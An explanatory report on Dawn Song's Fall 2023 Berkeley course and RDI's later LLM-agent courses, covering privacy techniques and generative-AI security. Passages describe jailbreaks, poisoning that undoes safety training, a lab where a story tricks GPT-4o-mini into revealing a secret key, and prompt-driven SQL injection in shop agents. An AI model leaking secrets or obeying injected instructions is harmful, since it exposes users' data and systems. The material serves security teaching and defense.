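# Responsible GenAI and Decentralized Intelligence: Dawn Song's Berkeley course of Fall 2023

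## What was the course, and what is on record about its teachers, speakers and lectures?

Responsible GenAI and Decentralized Intelligence was a computer science course at the University of California, Berkeley, in fall 2023. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who came to AI from computer security, taught it with the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI), which she co-directs. The course covered the safety, security and privacy of generative AI, its alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), and decentralization. It was listed as CS 194/294-196, a number Berkeley uses for special topics classes, whose subject changes from one semester to the next.

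Generative AI (GenAI) means models that produce text, images, code or other content. Decentralized intelligence means AI whose data, computation or control is spread across many parties. A chatbot that a single company trains and runs on its own servers is highly centralized. If twenty hospitals train a diagnostic model together and each keeps its own patients' records, the data are decentralized, though one firm may still own the model.

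Other universities also taught the hazards of generative AI that fall. University of Virginia's *Risks and Benefits of Generative AI and LLMs* (2023) was a seminar in which students read papers and led the discussion. Viswanath (2023) planned to cover toxic output, hallucination (fluent statements that are false) and the difficulty of filtering unwanted content in *CS 5914 Security Risks of Generative AI* at Virginia Tech. Neither title mentions decentralization, which is in the Berkeley title mostly because of Song and the center.

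### Dawn Song and RDI

Song took her PhD at Berkeley and later joined its faculty. SCAI's *Dawn SONG* (2023), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI dated December 4, 2023, near the end of the course, lists her interests as AI and deep learning, blockchain, security and privacy. Her honors include MacArthur and Guggenheim fellowships and a ranking as the most cited scholar in computer security. She also founded Oasis Labs, a blockchain and data-privacy company, according to ACM ByteCast's *Dawn Song*. A few days after the Singapore biography, in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, Song (2023) urged her audience to develop machine learning with attackers in mind. The interests listed in the Singapore biography do not include the phrase "AI safety", but a more recent biography, Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*, lists AI safety and security first and replaces "blockchain"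 with "decentralization technology".

RDI was still a young center in 2023. On February 2, 2022, the Algorand Foundation (2022), which supports the Algorand blockchain, announced that it would back RDI's plans for certification courses in blockchain and decentralized finance (financial services on a blockchain without a bank in the middle). In that announcement, Jocelyn Weber Phipps, RDI's deputy director, called the center new and pointed to its online course on decentralized finance, which had thousands of students from more than 30 countries, and to the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator, a program for start-ups that takes no stake in them. RDI also formed a joint center with Imperial College London. The Algorand Foundation lists the scalability and privacy of blockchains among its main research areas.

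AI hardly comes up in those announcements outside the center's name. Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Decentralization & AI* (2025), a set of slides for possible sponsors, states a broader mission of advancing both decentralization and decentralized intelligence and making them accessible to everyone. According to the slides, the center has 18 faculty members from across the campus and two co-directors: Song for AI, AI security and decentralization technology, and Christine Parlour for finance.

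### What the center was doing in 2023

Song's teaching just before the course was also about blockchains. In Fall 2022 she taught a class called Entrepreneurship in Web3 (internet services built on blockchains), according to *UC Berkeley Coursework*, a Berkeley student's list of classes. The following spring she taught in a massive open online course, or MOOC, on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone could prove that an account holds enough money for a payment while keeping the balance secret.

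Song shared the teaching with Dan Boneh, Shafi Goldwasser, Justin Thaler and Yupeng Zhang. *Berkeley ZKP MOOC 2023 Spring*, a set of notes by someone who followed the lectures, starts with Goldwasser on how interactive proofs work. It then covers SNARKs, which are proofs short enough for a computer to check quickly, and the programming and algebra behind them. Zhang's *Teaching* page confirms the semester. It also lists a Fall 2018 Berkeley class, Blockchain and CryptoEconomics, for which UC Berkeley names Song and three postdocs, including Zhang. So the online course grew out of teaching that began about five years earlier.

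On August 27, 2023, the center held a summit that gave AI equal billing. Berkeley RDI's *Future of Decentralization, AI, and Computing Summit* (2023) announced two keynote speakers, Goldwasser and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, in the Pauley Ballrooms on campus, with a livestream on the center's channel. Berkeley RDI later reported that more than 1,000 people attended in person. A year later, the center held a successor in New York, the *Summit on Responsible Decentralized Intelligence* (2024).

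The program had four themes, going by a description that a personal blog reposted in April 2024 as *Future of Decentralization, AI, and Computing Summit* (2024):

- decentralized infrastructure for machine learning: training models, running them, tracing where they came from, and guaranteeing that nobody has tampered with them
- open-source data, models and tools
- personalized AI that people can trust with private information
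- a democratic, decentralized process for governing AI and aligning it

The blog is a second-hand source, but the text is probably genuine, since RDI's 2025 slides describe a fully decentralized, open-source stack in nearly the same words. The description ends with the hope of progress in "responsible AI with decentralization", which is very close to the title of Song's course that semester.

The summit is therefore the best available source on how the two subjects in the course title were connected, but a poor one on the lectures. Its program was not the course syllabus, and there is no evidence that anyone who spoke on August 27 also spoke in Song's class.

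### The number 194/294-196

Berkeley's computer science department uses CS 194 for undergraduate special topics and CS 294 for graduate ones, and the digits after the hyphen identify the topic. CS 194/294-196 is therefore a single class in which undergraduates enroll under 194 and graduate students under 294. According to UC Berkeley's *Computer Science*, the department's part of the 2023–24 guide, undergraduates need the instructor's consent to take CS 194 and may repeat it for credit only when the topic changes. UC Berkeley's *Computer Science (COMPSCI)* sets no limit on repeating CS 294. Either can be worth one to four units, so the number alone does not show how much work Song's class involved.

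The same number can refer to different subjects in CS 194 and CS 294. In the guide, topic 131 under CS 194 is about designing technology to counter violent extremism, while CS 294-131 was a deep-learning seminar that Song ran with Trevor Darrell. Titles also change over time. The guide still lists topic 196 as "Technology of Decentralization and Decentralized Intelligence", which is nearly the name of a class Berkeley taught in Spring 2022. It includes the topic among the electives that undergraduates could count toward the major.

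The Fall 2023 title kept "Decentralized Intelligence" from the earlier title and replaced "Technology of Decentralization" with "Responsible GenAI". Judging by its title, the course seems to have been a decentralization class that added generative AI, but the title doesn't show how closely the lectures followed it.

From 2024, Berkeley used the number CS 194/294-196 for courses on LLM agents, which are large language models that plan and act through tools instead of only answering. A search for that number today is likely to find those later courses, and their speakers and recordings are not evidence about the Fall 2023 course.

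### Who taught it

The main independent evidence for the class is the student's list, *UC Berkeley Coursework*. Its Fall 2023 entries include CS 194-196, Responsible GenAI and Decentralized Intelligence, with Dawn Song and Matei Zaharia as instructors.

The student's list is good evidence for the course's title, its semester and Song's role. The student marked the Spring 2024 classes as subject to change, which suggests they wrote the list around the end of the fall semester, when the class was fresh in their mind. The list's entry for another Fall 2023 course, deep reinforcement learning with Sergey Levine, also matches UC Berkeley's record, which shows the course running that semester with Levine as one of its instructors. The list gives only the undergraduate half of the number for Song's course, as one would expect from an undergraduate.

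Zaharia is the less expected name. Databricks' *Matei Zaharia* describes him as a co-founder and chief technology officer of Databricks, a data and AI software company, and an associate professor at Berkeley. As a doctoral student there in 2009, he started Apache Spark, software that spreads the processing of large data sets over many machines. His more recent research links language models to outside sources of information, such as search systems. This work suits the GenAI half of the title better than the blockchain half. He and Joseph Gonzalez also taught a Berkeley course that fall on the computer systems beneath AI, with an emphasis on generative models.

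None of that confirms a role in Song's course, and no second source for one has been found. The evidence shows only a listing as co-instructor, which might mean a full teaching partnership, a few lectures, or just a name in the enrollment system.

### Speakers, lectures and recordings

General web searches found no guest lecture, teaching assistant or student project linked to this course by name. The searches did not cover news reports, RDI's own site or the personal pages of likely speakers, where the names may well appear.

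It is a reasonable guess that the Fall 2023 course had guest speakers, because two of Song's earlier classes did, but those classes ran in 2017 and 2018 and are weak evidence about 2023. The deep-learning seminar met once a week for an hour and a half, and at each meeting a visitor from a university or a company presented new research. *Review of Deep Learning (CS 294-131) at Berkeley* (2017), written by a student, calls this a low-commitment arrangement for the two professors, who had no lectures or exams to prepare. The 2018 blockchain class also had guest speakers, and it had a mailing list for people who wanted to hear about the talks without enrolling.

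Special-topics classes can also be hard to trace because students may list them without a title. *Coursework*, by another Berkeley student, lists only "CS 194 Special Topics" for both Fall 2021 and Spring 2022. A search for Song's class would miss anyone who took it in 2023 and recorded it that way.

No video title in a February 2025 copy of RDI's YouTube list mentions this course. The list includes eight talks on the security, safety and inner workings of language models, placed between the zero-knowledge lectures of Spring 2023 and a lecture from the 2024 agents course. These talks may be recordings of this course, but their titles give only a speaker and a subject, so assigning them to Fall 2023 would be guesswork.

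We also can't conclude much from the absence of Song's lectures from the list, because the list is incomplete. It includes only one lecture from the 2024 agents course, the second, although that course had finished by the time the list was copied. None of its titles mentions the August 2023 summit either, although Berkeley RDI had directed online visitors to a livestream of the summit on the same channel. Song's lectures could be among the channel's live streams, which YouTube keeps separate from ordinary uploads, or they could be unlisted videos, which only people with the link can open. They could also be on a university server, or they may never have been recorded.

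This account does not use the course's web page, so it lacks the syllabus and readings, the names of any guest speakers, the meeting times, the number of units, the assignments and projects, the enrollment, and whether people outside Berkeley could follow along, as they could with the zero-knowledge course. RDI may have published all of this.

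## What did Dawn Song mean by responsible AI and decentralized intelligence?

Song came closest to explaining the course title in an interview from late 2022, a paper on the security of generative AI from August 2023, and a short talk from that December. These sources show what Song thought around that time, but they don't record what students heard in the course.

The interview, for the podcast SuperDataScience, took place on stage at a data science conference in San Francisco. Song explained the name of her center word by word. "Responsible" covered privacy, compliance with regulation, fairness, ethics, diversity, and a level playing field for innovators. Her examples of misuse were fake videos and fake news for AI, and scams and attacks for blockchain. She did not list AI systems that escape their developers' control, a central worry in AI safety research.

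"Decentralized" meant building systems that work without a central party everyone has to trust. Song called this the most secure way to build, because such a system can keep working after an attacker has taken over some of its parts. An attacker who takes over enough parts still defeats the system, and the number needed depends on the design.

"Intelligence" was about making decisions, and Song expected autonomous agents to make more and more of them. She wanted individuals, rather than a few big technology companies, to control the agents that act for them.

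Song also described a "responsible data economy". AI needs data, and much of the useful data is sensitive. In this economy, people would have better privacy, rights over their data and a fair share of its value, while society would still get as much use out of the data as possible. Privacy can conflict with that use. A hospital that shares nothing protects its patients well, but nobody outside learns anything from their records. Song's answer was a set of techniques for computing on data without handing it over.

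### Computing on data without handing them over

Federated learning leaves the data where they are. A central server sends the current model to, say, twenty hospitals. Each hospital improves it a little on its own records and sends back only the changes. The server combines the changes and starts another round. Song co-wrote the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* with Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), and thought it was the most cited paper on the subject. In the interview she also mentioned a version with no server, in which the participants communicate directly.

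The records stay where they are, but the model updates can reveal information about them. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues make the MIT Media Lab's case for decentralization, but they also list attacks that reconstruct training data and attacks that plant hidden behavior in the shared model. They point out that whoever runs the server still controls who takes part.

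Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read. With an additively homomorphic scheme, anyone can combine the encrypted versions of 3 and 4 into an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers, which ordinary encryption does not allow. A scheme that also handles multiplication is "fully" homomorphic and can run a machine-learning model. A hospital could send a company an encrypted scan and get back an encrypted diagnosis that only the hospital can read.

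The hospital doesn't have to trust the company to keep a secret, because the company never learns it. But Song told SuperDataScience that even a small model could take a very long time with this method. Singh and colleagues add that most such methods assume the data come from a single source, whereas twenty hospitals would use twenty different keys.

Secure multi-party computation takes less computation in some settings, but it requires some trust. Suppose three universities want to count the yes answers in a survey without seeing anyone's answer. They count yes as 1 and no as 0, and keep only the last two digits of any sum. Ann can split her yes into 37, 58 and 6, which add up to 101, or 1. Ben can split his no into 12, 71 and 17, which add up to 100, or 0. Each university gets one number from each person, and that number looks random on its own. The universities add up the numbers they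 hold and publish the totals, 49, 29 and 23. These add up to 101, or 1, so there was one yes. Trust is needed because the three universities could read every answer if they all pooled their numbers.

Song's main example of the method in use was a survey of Instagram users. Meta wanted to check whether its models treated people of different races alike, which required data on their race. Song's company, Oasis Labs, helped design the system that Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes. An outside survey company collected answers from volunteers and filed each one under a random number. Meta knew which number belonged to which user, but not the answers. The survey company split the answers into shares and sent them to several institutions, including Northeastern University and Texas Southern University. Those institutions could compute totals,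 such as the sum of a model's scores for one group, and they added random noise to the totals before sending them to Meta.

This clever design has a weak spot. The survey company had each person's answers listed under a number, and Meta knew whose number it was. The company was to delete its copy of the answers within 30 days of uploading the shares. Before it did, the two could have matched every answer to a person by comparing lists. Secret sharing keeps the answers from the universities, but as Meta describes the system, only rules stopped Meta and the survey company from combining their lists.

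Federated learning, encryption and secret sharing protect data during a computation, but the result can still reveal some of that data. Song's group showed this with a language model trained on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the collapsed energy company. Some of the emails contain social security and credit card numbers, and an attacker could extract them just by querying the model.

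Differential privacy limits that kind of leak. Take two data sets, x₁ and x₂, that are identical except that one includes your record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr(M(x₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x₂) ∈ S)

Adding or removing your record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about you from the result.

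### A worked example of differential privacy

The simplest case is a survey technique from 1965 called randomized response. A researcher might ask 1,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Each person therefore answers truthfully with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

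Suppose 300 of the 1,000 taxpayers are cheats. About 225 of them will answer yes, and so will about 175 of the 700 honest taxpayers, for a total of about 400, or 40%. To estimate the share of cheats from the answers, call that share p. The expected share of yes answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, or 0.25 + 0.5p. Setting that equal to 0.40 gives p = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.30, which matches the true share.

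A tax cheat is three times as likely as an honest taxpayer to answer yes (3/4 against 1/4) and a third as likely to answer no. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The proof is in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), and Ligett's lecture slides, *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (2016), reproduce it.

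This protects you only partly. Of the 400 people who answer yes, 225 are cheats, so someone who knows that 30% of the group cheat and sees your yes should raise their estimate of the chance that you cheated from 30% to 56%. You can still plausibly deny it. If you answer the same question again with fresh coins and say yes again, the chance rises to 79%. Privacy losses add up, so ε for the two answers together is 2 ln 3, and anyone who uses differential privacy has to keep count of the questions.

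The noise also makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 people, the estimate of 30% will typically be off by nearly 3 percentage points, and with 100 people by nearly 9. The method therefore suits organizations with a lot of data. It also doesn't hide facts about a whole group. If a survey finds that most landlords in a town cheat, the result reflects badly on every landlord there, including those who refused to take part.

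In 2022 Song complained that almost nobody used these techniques outside the research literature, apart from some specialized uses of differential privacy at Google and Apple. That has partly changed. NIST, the US standards agency, now calls differential privacy relatively mature and says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed it successfully. But the agency is concerned that buyers can't easily evaluate vendors' guarantees. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

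Multi-party computation can now also help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to look for bias. According to Jahangirirad, Kyi and Biega (2026), the Act lets companies process data such as ethnicity for this purpose only under strict privacy measures like multi-party computation. Oasis Labs built something similar for Instagram.

### Assuming an attacker

*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) is about misuse. It reports on a one-day workshop held at Google in June 2023. Song was one of 23 authors, so the paper is weaker evidence of her own opinions than the interview.

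The paper starts from the dual-use dilemma, in which the same technology can do both good and harm. Industrial ammonia provided fertilizer for farmers and chemical weapons for armies, and encryption protects files but also lets criminals hold them for ransom. According to the paper, generative AI gives new abilities to both attackers and defenders, and several unpredictable years lie ahead whichever side gains in the end.

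Most of the attacks in the paper are old ones that AI makes easier or more convincing. Bad grammar no longer gives scam emails away, and a model can tailor each email to its target using social media posts. Deepfakes spread false stories, attackers use models to help write malicious software, and people who lacked the skill for an attack can now try one. The models also have weaknesses. They generate false information, they can repeat private data from their training, and attackers can slip instructions into a model's input or corrupt its training data.

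The proposed defenses include models that search software for flaws, detectors for machine-written text, and watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in a model's output. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that some of these worked badly. One watermark detector caught 97% of marked text, but only 15% after five rounds of automatic paraphrasing. Attackers can also frame a model's developer by copying the model's watermark into human writing. The paper therefore recommends several layers of defense: training a model on people's judgments of its answers, filtering its inputs and outputs, and paying experts to attack the system before criminals do.

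Song's December 2023 talk focused on attackers. Song argued that they have always followed new technology and have sometimes been ahead of it. Attackers can gain more as AI controls more systems, and misuse can do more damage as AI becomes more capable. Safety measures therefore need to work even when users behave badly.

The evidence came partly from DecodingTrust, a set of tests that Song's group had helped develop. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 under ordinary conditions but could be more vulnerable to attack, possibly because it was better at following instructions, including an attacker's. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer. Other researchers had shown that a few malicious training examples could completely undo a model's safety training. Song said that research on attacks had made tremendous progress, while defenses had advanced extremely slowly and no effective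 general defense existed. One partial remedy she offered was to read and adjust a model's internal activity to make the model more honest.

Song was still worried in 2025, when she co-wrote *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and data leaks among the serious security problems of AI models. Song and her co-authors found that most AI-driven attacks on software were still laboratory demonstrations, while attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfakes, were already happening on a large scale. They predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and recommended giving defenders early access to new models.

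In April 2026 Anthropic did something very similar. It gave only a small group of large US organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the technology firms in this program with Chinese firms that could not join. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

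The two-thirds figure overstates the benefit, because the share of flaws that were exploited fell largely as a result of the firms disclosing many more flaws. The number exploited did not change. Finding many more flaws without giving attackers more victims is still a good result, but Mosk did not find that attacks declined. The comparison also wasn't random, since Anthropic chose the firms, and the data don't show whether users installed the fixes. With those caveats, the study supports early access for defenders. It is also some evidence against the prediction that attackers would gain more, at least for software flaws, but it provides no evidence about phishing.

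### Does spreading control make AI safer?

The defenders had a head start only because one company could decide who got the model, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI to be both responsible and decentralized. But central control has drawbacks too. Mosk concluded that the restricted release opened a security gap between firms in different countries, because Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia, regardless of their conduct.

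In 2022, Song argued for decentralization on the grounds that no single failure should bring a system down and no single company should run everyone's agents. Barrett and colleagues added that only rich companies can afford to train the largest models, which gives a handful of them great influence over information and decisions. They also argued that a company that lives on profit may spend too little on safety research. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterweights and Complementarities*, go further and present blockchain as a counterweight to AI's tendency to concentrate data and power. But they concede that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralization, which depends on how people design and govern the system.

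The main worry about decentralized AI is whether it can be shut down. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two approaches that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several data centers, while in decentralized training, many parties contribute computers over the internet and nobody is in charge. Newer methods make both easier because they cut communication between machines by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups have used them to train models of about 10 billion parameters on computers across several continents, though these models performed worse than others of similar size.

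In a fully peer-to-peer network, training continues when a machine drops out because the others reorganize. Song praised this kind of robustness in 2022, but it protects a system equally well from attackers and regulators who want to stop it. No training network was fully decentralized when Kryś and colleagues wrote, though several developers were aiming for one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that such networks have no off switch, and adds that if distributed training keeps growing, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs.

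Open models raise a similar problem even without a network. Once people can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from retraining it. Barrett and colleagues favored open-source models for their transparency but noted that attackers can get them too. Researchers had already used open chatbots to develop attacks that also worked on closed ones such as ChatGPT.

Defenders of decentralization can reply that whoever controls an off switch could abuse it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes this argument about controls built into AI chips, which a government could use to watch legitimate research, hold back commercial rivals or cut off countries it dislikes. This is a serious objection to a badly governed off switch, but it doesn't show that having none would be safer. The paper calls for open standards and institutional safeguards around such controls rather than abandoning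 them.

A second reply is that decentralized training is too weak to be a threat. Kryś and colleagues expect the big companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any method the volunteers invent. But if decentralized models stay well behind, they won't do much to reduce the big companies' control either. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralized training as a direct attack on the bottleneck of concentrated computing power. If that attack succeeds, regulators will no longer be able to use the bottleneck to control AI.

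Singh and colleagues accept that privacy and anonymity make bad actors harder to catch, and propose that a network of well-equipped "super-nodes" enforce the rules. That might work, but it gives some of the control back to a few parties.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what is being decentralized. The Instagram survey spread data and computation across several institutions, but Meta gave up no power: it still controlled its models and decided which questions to ask. Nobody lost the ability to shut a system down. Ordinary federated learning is similar, because whoever runs the server can stop the training. The two halves of the course title therefore fit together well when it comes to data. They conflict over control of the models, because the same change that gives people more freedom also removes safeguards.

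Song wanted both kinds of decentralization. Neither the interview nor the talk explains how anyone would stop a dangerous system that has no center. The 2023 paper comes closest to addressing this, in a short caveat about open models.

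## How did RDI's courses change after 2023?

RDI followed the Fall 2023 class with at least four courses in two years. In Spring 2024 it taught the foundations and safety of large language models, and from that fall on it taught LLM agents in courses that anyone could follow online. None of the four titles mentions decentralization, and only the Spring 2024 title mentions safety.

### Language models and their safety

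In Spring 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety, co-taught *Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety*, presumably with Song. He later announced that the lecture videos were online and pointed people who wanted a more conceptual AI safety course to a separate one.

Those videos are probably the eight talks in RDI's YouTube list that have no course name, given by David Bau, Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Bo Li, Yuandong Tian, Nicholas Carlini, Eric Wallace and Martin Wattenberg. Their subjects fit the title of the Spring 2024 course, Hendrycks was one of its teachers, and the talks come just before a Fall 2024 lecture in the list. The match is uncertain because the other seven speakers aren't named in any schedule for the class, but the talks fit Spring 2024 better than Fall 2023, which has no known recordings.

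The speakers' specialties give a rough idea of what the videos cover. Bau and Wattenberg are known for studying what happens inside neural networks, and Carlini and Wallace for attacks that make a language model repeat its training data. The set of videos may be incomplete, because one viewer found none by a speaker called Lukasz and asked which video covered the foundations of language models.

### Agents for everyone

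If you ask a chatbot for a cheap flight, it gives you advice, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, choose a flight and pay for it. The agent is more useful, but a mistake or a successful attack costs money.

Song taught *Large Language Model Agents* in Fall 2024 with Xinyun Chen, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a former student of hers. Involution Hell's *CS294/194-196 Large Language Model Agents*, a page on a community study site, lists it under the same course number as the Fall 2023 class. ACTION (2024), a research institute for AI and cybersecurity where Song is a co-principal investigator, announced that the public version would be a MOOC with a dozen guest speakers and an eight-week hackathon.

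The course had 12 lectures, on Monday afternoons from September 9 to December 2. The schedule, UC Berkeley's *Large Language Model Agents* (2024), lists 13 speakers. Only Song, Percy Liang of Stanford and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon represented universities. Most of the others came from technology companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA and Anthropic.

Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind began with reasoning. Models answer more accurately when they write out intermediate steps. For example, a model asked to join the last letters of "Ada Lovelace" does better if it first writes that "Ada" ends in a and "Lovelace" ends in e, and only then answers "ae". It also helps to have the model solve the same problem several times and take the most common answer. Zhou also covered failures. Irrelevant details distract models, changing the order of the facts can make their answers worse, and they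 struggle to correct themselves unless someone tells them they are wrong.

Most of the lectures that followed were about building AI systems. Shunyu Yao of OpenAI gave a history of agents, and other speakers covered software for connecting models to tools and documents, agents that write code, agents for office work, and robots. Jim Fan of NVIDIA described robot training data as a pyramid, with a small amount of expensive real-world data at the top, simulated data in the middle, and a large amount of low-quality internet data at the bottom.

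Safety came up mostly at the end of the semester. Ben Mann presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company matches its safeguards to what its models can do. Song gave the last lecture.

The campus class and the MOOC shared lectures but had different coursework. Coconote's *Exploring Large Language Model Agents* (2024), a set of notes on the first meeting, describes weekly readings, labs and a semester-long project in groups of five. Group members had to be enrolled for the same number of units. Groups could build an application, make a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems), improve what agents can do, make agents safer, or work on decentralized systems of many agents.

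People online could just watch the lectures. Those who wanted a certificate had to take a short multiple-choice quiz after each lecture, graded only on completion. They also had to publish a post of about 500 words about the course on Twitter, LinkedIn or Medium, with a link to the course website, which gave RDI free publicity. Higher certificates required three labs or a hackathon project.

Two of the three labs were about security. In *LLM Agents MOOC*, a student describes getting GPT-4o-mini to reveal a secret key by telling it a story about an intern named Bilbo Baggins and a wizard whose spells were written in code. The student then had to defend a model and found that harder. This was one person's experience, but Song had made the same point about research on attacks and defenses a year earlier. In the other lab, students used several cooperating agents to summarize restaurant reviews.

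Notes on Coconote put enrollment at the start of the semester at more than 400 students on campus and nearly 5,000 online. The notes were apparently written by software and call Song "Donan", so these figures need some caution. RDI's own figures cover all its agents courses together. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit 2025 Livestream* (2025) gives over 25,000 registered learners, and the center's newsletter gave about 40,000 by February 2026. None of these figures shows how many people finished.

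### The two courses of 2025

*Advanced Large Language Model Agents* ran from January to April 2025 under a new number, 194/294-280, according to *Berkeley Agentic AI + Advanced LLM Agents*, an independent study site. Chen gave the opening lecture, on getting better reasoning from a model without retraining it. The course was more specialized than the previous one and had three lectures on mathematical proof. In a formal proof language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, so an AI system can learn by trial and error without a person grading its attempts. Thomas Hubert described how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, learned this way.

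Charles Sutton's lecture was about agents that write code and agents that find security flaws. One of its topics, according to *Berkeley Rdi Agents Mooc Overview* (2025), a student's summary of all 12 lectures, was how to score an agent that gets several tries. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the chance that at least one of k attempts picked from them at random is a success is

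1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an agent looks for a flaw ten times and finds it three times. There are 45 possible pairs of attempts, and 21 of them contain no success, so the score for two tries is 24/45, or 53%. That is much better than the 30% for a single try. The difference matters in security because an attacker who can test each attempt needs only one that works.

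*Agentic AI* began on September 15, 2025, and returned to the course number 194/294-196. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025), the center's newsletter, invited a global audience to watch online on Monday afternoons. Much of the course was about making agents work outside the laboratory. For example, Clay Bavor discussed voice agents, which must handle background noise and pronounce real names correctly.

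Sida Wang lectured on noise in benchmarks, which can make one model look better than another when it isn't. An agent whose true success rate is 50% will typically score about five percentage points too high or too low on a test of 100 tasks, so a three-point lead on such a test is weak evidence that one agent is better. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests.

### Song's lectures on agent safety

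Song closed all three agents courses with a lecture on safety. The one on December 2, 2024 covered how to make agents safe and trustworthy and how governments could base AI policy on science and evidence. One of its five readings was about policy. The other four covered research that Song had been discussing for a year or more: the DecodingTrust tests, methods for reading and adjusting a model's internal activity, and two papers on how attackers can extract training data that models memorize. Carlini and Wallace were among Song's co-authors on one of those two papers, so some of the Spring 2024 material probably carried over.

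The version of April 28, 2025 focused more on agents themselves. The student who summarized the course was struck by how often agent software was open to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. For example, a shop's agent might turn a customer's request into a database command and run it. An attacker could word a question about an order so that the model writes a command to delete every order, which the database would run. Song's examples included LlamaIndex, a tool for connecting models to documents. Jerry Liu of LlamaIndex had been a guest speaker in the previous course.

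The attack can work even when both parts of such a system function properly. The model writes what the customer seems to want, and the database runs a valid command. Song recommended several layers of defense. In the shop's case, one program could screen customers' requests, and the developers could train the model to resist manipulation. Another program could block any command that deletes records, and a monitor could watch for strange behavior while the agent runs.

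If each of four layers independently stopped 80% of attacks, about one attack in 600 would get through. But real layers are rarely independent. A request worded cleverly enough to get past the screening program may get past the model for the same reason. The rule against deleting records applies however a request is worded, so it probably adds more protection than another filter that depends on wording.

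The fullest notes, *Lecture 12*, cover the lecture of December 8, 2025, but are unfinished. Song sorted the risks of AI into misuse, such as scams; malfunction, such as bias and loss of control; and risks to society as a whole, such as those to privacy, copyright and the climate. She had not listed loss of control among the dangers in the 2022 interview. Otherwise, the case for worrying about attackers was almost unchanged from the December 2023 talk.

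Song also distinguished AI safety from AI security. Safety means preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security means protecting the system from people who want to harm or exploit it. If an agent that handles a company's email deletes a customer's files by mistake, that is a safety failure. If the agent forwards those files to a stranger because it followed instructions hidden in the stranger's email, that is a security failure. Both failures harm the customer, which is a good reason to teach the two subjects together.

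### How much of the teaching was about safety?

Published schedules for the three agents courses allow a rough count of lectures on safety, security, privacy or alignment. A lecture counts if its title names one of these topics or a clear example of one, such as a company's safety policy or the detection of security flaws. A session with two speakers counts once.

| Course | Semester | Number | Safety lectures |
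|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety | Spring 2024 | not confirmed | no full schedule |
| Large Language Model Agents | Fall 2024 | 194/294-196 | 2 of 12 (Mann, Song) |
| Advanced Large Language Model Agents | Spring 2025 | 194/294-280 | 2 of 12 (Sutton, Song) |
| Agentic AI | Fall 2025 | 194/294-196 | 1 of 12 (Song) |

The drop from two lectures to one is too small to mean much, and it depends on the counting rule. If only the words "safe", "secure", "privacy" and "alignment" counted, each course would have one such lecture. A looser rule would add Liang's Fall 2024 lecture, because its only listed reading was about testing how well language models can hack.

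The larger change came between Spring and Fall 2024. Safety was half the title of the Spring 2024 course and a main subject of its recorded talks, but it took up at most a sixth of the lectures in the agents courses. That count leaves out the two security labs and the safety projects of Fall 2024, and anything speakers said about safety in lectures on other subjects. The agents courses also reached far more people, so more students may have heard a lecture on safety than if RDI had kept to a specialized class.

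### Did one course grow out of another?

Song and RDI connect the Fall 2023 class to the later agents courses, two of which had the same course number. The number is weak evidence that they shared a syllabus, because Berkeley reuses these numbers for new subjects.

The three agents courses form a series. RDI advertised them as one and counts their learners together. It's a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the series grew out of the Fall 2023 class. Song had expected autonomous agents to make more and more decisions since at least 2022, so the subject could easily have come up in that class, but no surviving reading list or lecture shows that it did. ACTION says Song developed the MOOC with a Google DeepMind researcher, and mentions no earlier course.

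### Where decentralization went

In Fall 2024 decentralization was still one of the five kinds of project on campus, but judging by the titles, no lecture in the agents courses was about it. Fall 2025 had two lectures on multi-agent systems, by Noam Brown and Oriol Vinyals. Whether such a system is decentralized in Song's sense depends on who controls it. Many agents can share the work while a single company owns them all and runs them in one building.

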